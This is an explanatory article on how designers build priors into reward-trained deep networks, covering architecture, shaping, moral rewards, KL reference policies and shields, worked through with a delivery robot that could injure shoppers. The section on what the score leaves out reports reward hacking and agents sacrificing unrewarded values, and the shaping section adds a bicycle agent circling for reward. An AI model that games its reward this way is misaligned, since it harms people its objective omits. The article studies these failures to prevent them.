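# Built-in priors alongside reward in training deep networks

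## Reward-driven training and what a prior adds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a numerical score, the reward, that follows its actions. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, to choose the actions. Designers usually set these numbers randomly before training, so the network at first encodes almost no information about its surroundings and no preference among outcomes. Several researchers have proposed starting the network with a prior, which is something built in before training, such as assumptions about how objects move, a drive to explore or a principle against causing harm. The network would then learn the rest from reward.

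In 1950 Alan Turing compared a young child to a new notebook, with a little machinery and mostly empty pages, and imagined a machine that would fill its pages by learning from reward and punishment. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) recounts the passage and adds that most cognitive scientists now consider this an extreme account of how human minds start out. Deep networks that learn from reward are still much closer to Turing's notebook, because they begin with little built in.

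### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the program that acts) repeatedly receives a description of its situation, picks an action, and gets back a reward and a new situation. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts this with supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. The agent gets no right answer, only a score for the action it chose, sometimes long afterwards. Its actions also determine which situations it meets next.

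The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. In the simplest deep version, the policy is the network itself, which takes in a camera image and outputs a probability for each available action. The network's adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities, so learning means changing the weights.

Training aims to raise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from the present onward, with later rewards counting for less:

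G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives the example of an agent that earns a single reward of 1 for reaching its goal. With γ = 0.99, arriving after 15 steps is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 and arriving after 17 steps is worth 0.84, so a faster route scores slightly higher. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

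Suppose a delivery robot has two routes to its customers. The quick route earns 10 points but runs through a crowded shopping arcade, where the robot knocks into people and hurts some of them. The slow route goes around the arcade, harms nobody and earns 6 points. The points measure only how promptly the robot delivers.

Let p be the probability that the robot takes the quick route. Its average reward is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p. Policy gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, adjust the weights in the direction that raises this average. If a single weight w sets the probability through the S-shaped curve p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), the slope of the average reward with respect to w is 4p(1 − p), which is positive for every p between 0 and 1. If w starts at 0, so that p is 0.50, and each step adds half the slope to w, p rises to 0.62, 0.73 and 0.80 in the first three steps and keeps climbing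 toward 1.

A real agent has no access to this formula, so it has to estimate the slope from trips it has made. Murphy notes that such estimates vary so much from sample to sample that learning can be slow. The agent must also explore by sometimes trying an action that it currently rates lower. A robot that started on the slow route and never tried the other would stay at 6 points indefinitely.

### How much experience it takes

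This trial and error adds up to a lot of practice. By Lake and colleagues' calculation, the deep Q-network, a 2015 system that learned 49 Atari video games from screen images and the game score, trained on about 924 hours of play per game. The professional gamer it was compared with had about two hours of practice. On Frostbite, a game that rewards planning several moves ahead, the network still reached less than 10% of the human's score. Its designers had built in little beyond some assumptions about the structure of images, so it had to learn both to see and to play from scratch for each game, while the gamer could draw on a lifetime of seeing and acting. This makes the comparison uneven, and that difference is what interests people who want to build priors.

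Newer algorithms need far less play. A standard test, Atari 100k, allows an agent only 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or about 1.85 hours of play per game according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). Researchers convert the agent's score to a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 1. Some games remain hard with so little play. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), the best of four agents averaged 1,204.5 points on Alien, compared with 184.8 for random play and 7,128 for the human. That is 0.15 on the scale, and the equivalent score on Amidar is 0.16.

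The gap varies widely between games. In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) had 20 people play eight simple video games for 100 seconds each, after explaining only the controls, and trained two standard algorithms on the same games. On six of the games, at least one algorithm matched the human average. Matching it took a million steps on a copy of Flappy Bird and 81 million on a copy of the platform game CoinRun. Neither algorithm matched it on the other two games. Truong and colleagues did not tune the algorithms for individual games, so a specialist could probably improve on these numbers.

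Part of the difficulty is that rewards are rare. Murphy describes tasks in which nearly every action earns zero reward. If the delivery robot had to make ten correct left-or-right turns to make a delivery, and chose each turn at random, it would succeed about once in 1,024 attempts and learn almost nothing from the failures.

The number of training steps may hardly matter in a simulator. The PlayTrain software runs about 350,000 training steps per second with the larger of its two networks on one machine with four high-end graphics processors, so 81 million steps take around four minutes. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists the need for very many samples among the field's main challenges, but it also points out that AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, surpassed human champions in days, while people train for years. The need for so many samples becomes a serious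 obstacle when the experience has to be real, because somebody may get hurt on each exploratory trip through the arcade.

### What the score leaves out

More experience for the robot would not help the people in the arcade, because the task score has no term for them. A robot that had mastered the task would take the quick route every time.

An incomplete score does not always lead to a bad choice. Suppose the designer, on reflection, would put the harm of each quick trip at 3 points. The quick route is then worth 7 overall, still more than 6, and the robot's choice is the one the designer would have made. The score ranks the routes wrongly only if the harm exceeds 4 points. At 5 points, for example, the quick route is worth only 5. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) has a similar case with a cleaning robot that earns 1 point per room, while its owner values the attic at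 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 3. Cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more points than cleaning the kitchen alone, 2 to 1, but is worth less to the owner, 2.5 to 3. If the owner valued the kitchen at 2, both rankings would favor the attic and bedroom. Reward hacking is the field's term for doing well on the reward as written but poorly by the standard the designer had in mind.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world in which people care about several features, the reward includes only some of them, and all of them compete for limited resources. They prove that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value in that state. Otherwise, the agent could still reduce an omitted feature slightly to increase an included one, so the state would not be final.

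Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. Overall value rises for a while as the system improves, then levels off and falls. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the two unrewarded quantities can't fall below zero, pushing them to zero leaves about 7.1 for each of the others, for a total of about 14.1. The theorem assumes a fixed reward, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can do better by revising the reward as the system runs.

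An untrained network poses little danger of catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use a randomly initialised network as their standard case of a policy that contains no information about the world or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot controlled by one would fall over and lie there. Under the conditions of their model, catastrophe comes from great competence in pursuit of a fixed reward for outcomes, and a reward that prevented it would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. The proof applies to a limiting case, an idealised agent that always finds the best policy for its reward. It still suggests a hard question about where the missing information would come from if a prior is to make up for what the reward omits.

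### Priors and inductive bias

The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. Bayes' rule yields the probability afterwards:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is the hypothesis and E the evidence. P(H) is the prior, P(E | H) is the chance of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the chance of seeing it at all.

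Suppose the designer gives the robot a prior of 0.9 that the arcade on the quick route is usually busy. On the first morning, the camera shows an empty arcade. If a busy arcade looks empty 20% of the time and a disused one always does, the probability of seeing an empty arcade is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28, and the updated probability that the arcade is usually busy is 0.18 / 0.28, or 0.64. A second robot that started at 0.5 would drop to 0.17 after the same picture. The first robot should still slow down for people, while the second has little reason to. More evidence can shrink this difference, since two more empty mornings would bring the first robot down to 0.07. A prior of exactly 1 would stay at 1 whatever the camera showed.

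Priors vary in strength as well as in what they favour. Murphy illustrates this with two gambling machines that pay out at unknown rates. For one machine the prior treats every payout rate as equally likely, and for the other it favours rates near one half. Both priors give an even chance of winning on the first try. After a single win, the estimated chance of winning rises to 2/3 for the first machine but only to 3/5 for the second.

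Exact updating of this kind is very hard with a deep network, and most designers do not attempt it. Writers on the subject therefore use "prior" more loosely, to mean anything in place before the task's own data or reward arrive that makes some learned behaviours more likely than others. Examples include the network's architecture, weights from earlier training, and an extra reward for avoiding collisions.

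A related term is inductive bias, which means whatever leads a learner to prefer one solution over another when both fit the training data equally well. Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, apply the same small filter at every position in a picture. Because of this bias, a network that has learned to detect a pedestrian on the left can generally detect one on the right. A network without that layout might fit the same training pictures and miss her. Without any inductive bias, a learner would have no basis for choosing a particular answer outside its training data, so the term is not a criticism. Besides breaking ties, a prior can outweigh evidence. The robot that started at 0.9 still rated a busy arcade more likely than not, although the picture alone favored the opposite conclusion.

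### Intrinsic, innate and top-down

Proposals for priors often use "intrinsic", "innate" and "top-down" interchangeably, though they mean different things. This may be because all three apply to some priors, such as a penalty for harm that a designer writes into a robot before training, but only some of them apply in other cases.

Rewards are extrinsic or intrinsic depending on their source. The robot's 10 points are extrinsic because they are the score for the task it was set. An intrinsic reward comes from a rule that the designer built into the agent, commonly a bonus for actions it has seldom tried, and supplements or replaces the task score. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) describes an agent that learned its intrinsic reward from feedback. A simulated caregiver rewarded the agent for reaching a green square on a small grid, and a second network learned to predict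 those rewards. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left. An ordinary agent soon stopped reaching the square, but an agent that now received the second network's predictions as its reward kept reaching it. The designers had built in the switch from the caregiver's rewards to the predictions, but the content of the reward came from the caregiver's feedback, so it was neither innate nor set top-down by a written principle. Such a reward can also be wrong. When the second network had only a twelfth of the data, the agent went round in loops that earned internal reward and reached the square less often.

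"Innate" describes whatever is present before the learner's own experience begins, whether evolution, a designer or earlier training put it there. If the delivery robot starts work with weights trained on recordings of human couriers, and slows down near people as a result, that habit is innate with respect to the new job. The habit came from examples and involves no intrinsic reward. Lake and colleagues take a similar view of what they call "start-up software" in infants, in that an early ability can support later learning whether the infant was born with it or learned it.

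A top-down method derives behaviour from an explicit principle, while a bottom-up method infers it from examples, feedback or experience. In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) discuss giving language models, the networks behind chatbots, written instructions such as a rule to protect people's privacy. Such a rule in the prompt is top-down, but it arrives after training and adds no reward, so it is neither innate nor intrinsic. Tennant and colleagues find drawbacks in both approaches. Regulators can inspect explicit rules, but "harm" is very difficult to define for a robot that may meet any situation, and rules can contradict each other. Bottom-up learning adapts to new circumstances and can capture preferences that people struggle to put into words, but it needs a lot of data and comes without guarantees.

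### The general proposal

The shared proposal in this literature is to build in a prior before reward-driven training begins, then let the reward shape behaviour on top of it. Advocates expect the agent to learn from less experience, cope better with situations not covered in training, and treat people better where the task score doesn't account for them. Tennant and colleagues argue for an ethical version that combines stated moral principles with learning from experience.

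Evidence that a prior provides one of these benefits is not evidence that it provides the others. A convolutional layout can help the robot learn to recognise an arcade sooner, but it doesn't affect whether the robot drives through. Banning the quick route would protect the people inside and lose the robot 4 points per delivery, but it wouldn't help the robot find its way around a new town.

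## Five ways to build in a prior, and what each does to behaviour

A policy is optimal if no other policy earns a higher expected return. Some priors change which policy is optimal, and others change only how soon the agent finds it. With a prior about how objects look or move, the designer usually wants the optimal policy to stay the same. An ethical prior has to change it, because without one the delivery robot's optimal policy is to go through the arcade.

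Designers have five main ways to build in a prior. They can choose the network's architecture and initial weights, shape the reward, add an intrinsic reward, penalise departures from a reference policy, or impose a hard constraint. Many systems combine several of these.

### Architecture and initial weights

The architecture is the network's layout, including its inputs and how its layers connect. The initial weights are the weights the network has when training starts. Neither is part of the reward, so neither changes which policy is optimal for the task.

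The one-weight robot from the previous section started at w = 0. Suppose the designer starts it at w = −4 instead, perhaps by copying the weight from a robot that learned from careful couriers. Its probability of taking the quick route, p, then begins at about 0.02. With the same reward and step size, p takes 33 steps to pass one half, and then climbs toward 1 as before.

The delay can still matter, because a designer who stopped training after 20 steps would have a robot that took the slow route about 95% of the time. A real robot would also take longer to learn than calculated here, because at first it would try the quick route only about once in 55 trips and so have little experience of the larger reward. If two policies earn the same return, the initial weights may determine which one the network learns.

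An architecture can prevent a network from following the optimal policy. Suppose the shopkeepers lock the arcade at night, so the best policy is to take the quick route by day and the slow route after dark. A network that receives no information about the time or the light cannot follow that policy however long it trains, and can do no better than the best policy its inputs allow.

In the strict Bayesian version, the designer chooses a probability distribution over the weights themselves:

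p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) × p(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, D for the agent's experience, and ∝ for "is proportional to". Most researchers use a normal distribution (a bell curve) for the prior p(θ), which amounts to penalising large weights. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) trained agents on 18 simple tasks, pooled the final weights from one layer and found more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, fitted better and gave better-performing agents. A prior fitted to weights from other tasks did better still.

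Van der Vaart and colleagues also point out that knowledge about the real world is nearly impossible to translate into a distribution over a network's weights. A moral principle would presumably be even harder to translate, since nobody can say in advance which weights would make a network avoid crowds. Under standard statistical conditions, even a good prior over weights loses influence as data accumulate.

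### Reward shaping

Reward shaping adds rewards that guide learning toward good behaviour sooner. It is most useful when the task gives no reward until the end, as with the robot that had to make ten correct turns before it received any.

Careless shaping can change the task. In a 1998 experiment, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle, rewarding it for riding toward the goal but not penalising it for riding away. The program rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres (recounted in Klassen's 2016 slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

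In Klassen's simplified version, the agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. The designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so each back-and-forth gains 1 point. Without discounting, an agent that keeps going back and forth eventually earns more than one that reaches the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to the form of the extra reward and gave a form that avoids them. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might reflect how close the state is to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

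F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the final state's potential to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. In an endless task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the last term shrinks toward zero, so the result is the same. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy that starts from s₀ by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. As Klassen notes, this holds for all policies, not only the best ones, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is also nearly optimal without it.

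Suppose the designer of the delivery robot tries to use a potential to keep it out of the arcade. The depot has a potential of 2, the customer's door 0, the footpath on the slow route 5 and the arcade −50. For simplicity, let γ be 1. Entering the arcade earns −50 − 2 = −52, and leaving it for the customer's door earns 0 − (−50) = +50, for a total of −2. On the slow route the extra rewards are +3 and −5, which also total −2. The quick route is now worth 8 and the slow route 4, so the gap is still 4 points.

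The robot might avoid the arcade at first, because it encounters the 52-point loss before it has learned about the 50-point refund. Once it has learned both, it will go through the arcade. Shaping of this kind can speed up learning, but it can't make the optimal policy more ethical, because the theorem guarantees that the shaping leaves that policy unchanged, whether it reflects the designer's mistakes or morals.

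Other forms of shaping lack this protection. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that, apart from rescaling the reward, any change that does not come from a potential may produce a worse policy in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The notes *Reward Shaping* report that Evan Porteus described the potential-based transformation in 1975, and that Devlin and Kudenko extended the result in 2012 to potentials that change over time.

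Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed how close this form of shaping is to choosing initial values. Many algorithms keep a table of Q-values, where Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each action, Q-learning moves the entry part of the way toward what the agent has just experienced, in proportion to the error

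r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Suppose one learner starts with a table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward. Another learner gets no shaping but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). On their first update, the second learner's error is

r + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s)

Φ(s′) is the same for every a′, so it can move outside the maximum. The expression then becomes r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q₀(s′, a′) − Q₀(s, a), which is the first learner's error with shaping included. Both tables therefore change by the same amount, and the same argument applies to every later update.

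The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a given state, so an agent that picks the action with the highest value makes the same choice from either table. The two most common kinds of exploring agent also behave the same with either table. One occasionally acts at random, and the other chooses each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its value. Wiewiora concludes that designers who use a table might as well set its initial values and skip the shaping. With a continuous range of states there is no table to fill in, and a potential function may still be the easier way to supply the same knowledge.

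The equivalence also shows that a bad potential can slow learning. When an agent has to reach a goal, initial values below the true ones can make the time needed to find the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In environments without randomness, initial values that are too high avoid this, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than expected, so it moves on to the others. The best possible potential is the true value of each state, which would leave the agent almost nothing to learn, but a designer who already knew those values would have little need to train it.

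According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robotics projects have used simpler shaping rewards, which aren't guaranteed to leave the optimal behaviour unchanged. A system described as using "shaping" may therefore have extra rewards that change which behaviour is optimal.

### An added intrinsic reward

A designer who wants to change the optimal policy can add a reward that does not cancel. If H is the harm that an action causes and w is the weight the designer puts on it, the agent learns from

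R′ = R − wH

Let H be 1 for the quick route through the arcade and 0 for the slow route. The quick route is worth 10 − w and the slow route 6, so the robot prefers the slow route only if w exceeds 4. If every task reward grows tenfold, the routes are worth 100 − w and 60, and w must exceed 40. With a weight of 5, the robot would avoid the arcade under the original rewards but go through it under the new ones, even though the harm to people there is the same.

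More generally, the weight has to exceed the extra task reward from the harmful option divided by the extra harm it is expected to cause. The threshold is therefore higher when the harm is uncertain. If only one trip in four through the arcade hurts someone, the expected harm is 0.25 and the weight has to exceed 16.

A very large weight creates a different problem, because it can keep the robot from going out at all. Suppose the slow route has a one in a hundred chance of the same harm. With w = 1,000, that route is worth 6 − 10 = −4, so a robot that can earn 0 by staying in the depot will stay there. Whether that is too cautious is a moral question, and the designer has answered it by picking the weight, perhaps without meaning to.

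In 2021, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, set out to guarantee that an agent would learn to behave ethically, which they said existing approaches did not do. Their method produces what they call an ethical embedding. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives the combined reward as

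R₀ + wₑ(R_N + R_E)

R₀ is the task reward, and the ethical reward has two parts, R_N for respecting norms and R_E for praiseworthy acts. A policy is ethical-optimal if it maximizes the ethical reward and, among policies that do so, maximizes the task reward. The algorithm looks for a weight wₑ at which every optimal policy for the combined reward is ethical-optimal, and keeps the weight low to interfere with learning as little as possible. For the delivery robot, this weight is just above 4.

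The guarantee covers only the rewards used in the calculation, so a designer who raised the reward tenfold would have to recalculate the weight. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, extended the approach to several values ranked by priority. Their agent behaved differently depending on how they ranked safety, comfort and achievement (the agent's own task).

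A weighted sum can't produce some compromises, whatever the weight. Suppose the robot has a third route, a side street that earns 7 points and causes half the harm of the quick route. Its combined value is 7 − 0.5w. That beats the slow route only if w is below 2 and the quick route only if w is above 6, so the robot never takes it. If the side street earned 9 points, it would be the best route for any weight between 2 and 6. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) describes the general rule. If a designer plots each policy's task performance against its ethical performance, a weighted sum can find only points on the outer edge of the plot, where a straight line would touch it.

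An intrinsic reward need not move the optimum permanently. A bonus for rarely tried actions shrinks as the agent tries them, and once it is negligible, the task reward again determines the optimum. A moral reward has to persist for as long as the designer wants it to affect behaviour.

### A penalty for leaving a reference policy

A designer may find it easier to supply an example of acceptable behaviour than to score harm. A reference policy serves as that example. It is fixed in advance, and training penalises the agent for departing from it. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) describes it as a behavioural prior that could come from a language model or from human knowledge. In chatbots, it is usually the model before reward-driven training. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), that model supplies fluency, the ability to follow instructions and information about which responses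 are reasonable.

The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a single choice among actions a, with reference policy π₀ and new policy π, the agent maximises

Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π₀(a)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, and β sets its weight. Suppose the reference policy picks a harmless action 90% of the time and a harmful one 10% of the time. With β = 1, the penalty is 0.51 points for moving to an even split and 2.30 for picking the harmful action every time.

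*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimal policy in a few lines. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the derivation adds a multiplier λ for that condition. At the maximum, the slope with respect to each π(a) is zero:

r(a) − β(ln[π(a)/π₀(a)] + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives ln π(a) = ln π₀(a) + r(a)/β + c, where c is the same for every action. Taking exponentials of both sides gives

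π*(a) = π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that this is the only maximum. The whole objective equals β times the difference between ln Z and the KL divergence of π from π*. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match.

In the example, the odds of harmful to harmless start at 1 to 9. With β = 1, each extra point for the harmful action multiplies those odds by e, or about 2.72. The two actions become equally likely when the harmful action scores ln 9, or about 2.2, points more. At 5 points more, the odds are multiplied by about 148 to become 148 to 9, and the agent chooses the harmful action about 94% of the time.

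A higher β makes the agent more resistant to rewards for harm. At β = 3 the break-even point rises to 6.6 points, and the agent that can earn 5 extra points by doing harm does so 37% of the time. A stronger reference policy also helps, but its effect is limited because the reward is weighed against the logarithm of the prior, so growing rewards quickly overtake it. To keep the harmful action at 1% with β = 1 and 5 points at stake, the reference policy would have to choose it only about once in 14,700 times.

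#### Why this is a form of Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley pointed out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that the formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference policy acts as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood of the evidence, and Z as the normalising constant. The "evidence" is the assumption that the agent acts well, as measured by the reward.

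Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, makes this explicit by adding a yes-or-no variable for whether a step was optimal and setting the probability of "yes" to exp(r). A probability can't exceed 1, so rewards have to be zero or negative. In a single choice this restriction doesn't matter, since subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves π* unchanged.

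Korbak and colleagues use the comparison to explain why designers of language models need the penalty. Without it, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Updating a prior keeps much of the prior's variety. They concede that the Bayesian view so far offers limited guidance on practical settings, which would include the choice of β.

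That gap matters for an ethical prior. In ordinary Bayesian updating, the world determines how strong the evidence is, as it did when the robot's camera showed an empty arcade. Here the designer sets that strength through β and the scale of the reward. Longer training brings the policy closer to π* but does not change π*.

Moving the reference policy during training can weaken the prior. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) examined ProRL, a training method for reasoning models that periodically resets the reference to a more recent version of the model. If a designer did this with a harmful action earning 2.2 points more reward, and let each round of training finish, the probability of harm would rise from 10% to 50% in the first round, to 90% in the second and to nearly 99% in the third. Each round would start from the last one's result and count the same reward again.

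#### When the reward is silent, and when the prior is zero

When actions earn equal rewards, the reference policy determines their relative probabilities. Dymetman gives an example with five possible answers to a question. The reference policy gives three correct answers with probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong ones with probability 0.25 each. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. As β shrinks toward zero, π* approaches zero for the wrong answers and 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 for the correct ones, which keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. Without any penalty, a policy that always gave the first answer would earn just as much as this more varied one.

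The same would hold for a harmless and a harmful way of earning the same points. In theory, even a tiny penalty would preserve the preference for the harmless one. But real networks can't represent every distribution, and Dymetman argues that with a small β they tend to settle on a few correct answers instead of the ideal mixture. Some recent training methods drop the penalty.

If the reference policy gives an action zero probability, that probability stays at zero, because zero times any finite number is zero. The KL penalty for choosing the action would be infinite. Similarly, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that if the reference policy never succeeds at a task, the optimal policy under the penalty never succeeds either.

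Language models don't normally reach this limit. As Wu and colleagues note, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities never returns exactly zero, so every possible text keeps a tiny chance. Wu and colleagues compared models trained on problems with automatically checkable answers against their starting models, allowing up to thousands of attempts per question. In six comparisons, questions that only the trained model could solve made up at most 2% of its successes. But on a hard set of graph-colouring puzzles, training raised accuracy on the first attempt from 12% to 96%.

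These experiments were about reasoning, not harm, but they suggest how a reference policy might behave. Reward can take a behaviour that the model shows one time in eight and make it almost universal. Behaviour that hardly ever occurs usually stays rare, because the agent seldom tries it and so seldom gets the reward. A designer can't treat this tendency as a guarantee.

### Hard constraints

A hard constraint removes actions from the available choices whatever reward they would earn. One common method is shielding, in which a separate program checks the agent's actions and blocks the unsafe ones. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) gives the formula

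π_S(a | s) = π(a | s) × S(s, a) / Z

where S(s, a) is 1 if action a is safe in state s and 0 if it isn't, and Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the robot would choose the quick route 60% of the time, the slow route 30% and the side street 10%, a shield against the quick route changes the last two to 75% and 25%. If no action is safe, a default policy takes over.

Banning actions changes which behaviour is optimal, regardless of the size of the reward. With the quick route and the side street both banned, the robot takes the slow route whether the quick one would have earned 10 points or a million. Giving the banned actions probability zero in a reference policy has the same result. Korbak and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never curse. The designer sets the probability of every text containing a curse to zero, then rescales the other probabilities so that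 they keep their original proportions.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) says the main drawback of shielding is that somebody has to supply at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. If the model is wrong, the shield may discard the best safe action or let a harmful one through. In most of the paper's experiments, the shield also improved learning. In an uncertain world almost any action carries some risk, so *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

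A shield may also leave the agent's own preferences unchanged. Singh and colleagues repeat an earlier criticism that, with shielding, safety comes from the machinery rather than the agent. In the formula, the shield filters π without rewriting it, so without the shield, the robot in the example would go back to taking the quick route 60% of the time.

#### Limits on average harm

Some constraints limit only the average. A constrained Markov decision process, a standard model in this field, asks for the policy with the highest expected task reward among those whose expected cost stays within a budget d:

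maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

If the budget allows the delivery robot 0.25 harmful trips per delivery, its best policy is to take the quick route a quarter of the time, which earns an average of 7 points. The constraint strictly limits the average number of harmful trips but doesn't rule out any single one, so it is not a hard constraint on actions.

A common algorithm for this problem gives the agent R − λC as its reward and adjusts the weight λ during training, raising it when the average cost exceeds the budget and lowering it when the average cost falls below. For the robot, λ would settle around 4. If task rewards grew tenfold, λ, unlike a fixed moral weight, would adjust automatically, rising to around 40 unless the designer had capped it lower.

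The review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) found that researchers often write ethics into the reward or objective, either as an extra reward alongside the task or as a penalty for unethical behaviour. It treats such penalties as a kind of constraint. Singh and colleagues compared versions of both in Craftax, a survival game where an agent can gain points by killing harmless animals or cutting too much wood. The methods were indistinguishable in average points and average violations, but differed in how the violations were spread across games.

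With a budget of one violation, the worst tenth of games averaged 2.20 violations under a fixed weight and 1.14 under the adjustable one. A rule that gave credit for points only while that game stayed within its budget lowered the average to 1.04. Singh and colleagues compared agents with similar average scores, so the drop in violations did not come from less ambitious play. The result supports their argument that good behaviour in one game doesn't restore a creature killed in another, and that averaging across games obscures this.

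The table below shows the delivery robot's optimal policy under each kind of prior, at the original task rewards and at ten times those rewards. Only the two original routes are available.

| Prior | Optimum at 10 and 6 points | Optimum at 100 and 60 points |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights that favour the slow route | Quick route | Quick route |
| Shaping, with a potential of −50 for the arcade | Quick route | Quick route |
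| Moral reward with a weight of 5 on harm | Slow route | Quick route |
| Reference policy 90% slow, β = 1 | Quick route 86% of the time | Quick route almost always |
| Ban on the quick route | Slow route | Slow route |

### Whether a reward function is a prior

Calling a moral reward a prior uses the word loosely, and some writers object. Byrnes (2023), in the discussion of *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, gives the example of AlphaZero, which learns to win at Go at a superhuman level but would learn to lose just as expertly if its reward were reversed. Both versions have the same architecture, initial weights and penalty on large weights, and they behave identically before they see any data. Byrnes concludes that they have the same prior, and that the reward must be something other than a prior.

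The objection is compatible with rewards being important. The reward for chess takes one line to write, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The trained program's evaluations of positions contain, by Byrnes's estimate, millions of bits of information, and reversing the reward's sign would change nearly all of them. Byrnes thinks people's concern for others likewise depends on a fairly simple innate reward function. The other side in the exchange held that the exact reward matters less than the experience people learn from, since they learn most of what they value.

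Byrnes is right that a reward function is not a prior in the strict Bayesian sense, because it does not assign probabilities to anything before the evidence. The score for winning at Go isn't a prior in the looser sense either, because it is the task's own reward. But a penalty for harm that the designer adds to the delivery robot's reward is a prior in the looser sense, because the designer fixes it beforehand and it makes some learned behaviours more likely than others.

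The line between prior and reward is harder to draw for a reference policy because, as Levine notes, any uneven prior over actions can be absorbed into the reward. Suppose one agent's reference policy chooses the harmless one of two actions 90% of the time, and the agent receives the same reward for either. Another agent has an even reference policy but receives ln 9 more reward for the harmless action. With β = 1, both agents end up choosing the harmless action 90% of the time, so nobody could tell them apart from their behaviour after training.

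They differ in other circumstances. If each agent starts from its reference policy, the first chooses the harmless action 90% of the time before any training and the second only 50%, which is the difference that Byrnes's test detects. When the penalty for departing from the reference is raised to β = 10, the first agent still chooses the harmless action 90% of the time, but the second drops to 55%. To predict how a built-in preference will hold up, a designer therefore has to know whether it is in the reference policy or in the reward, even when the trained behaviour is the same.

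### Whether a pretrained model is a prior

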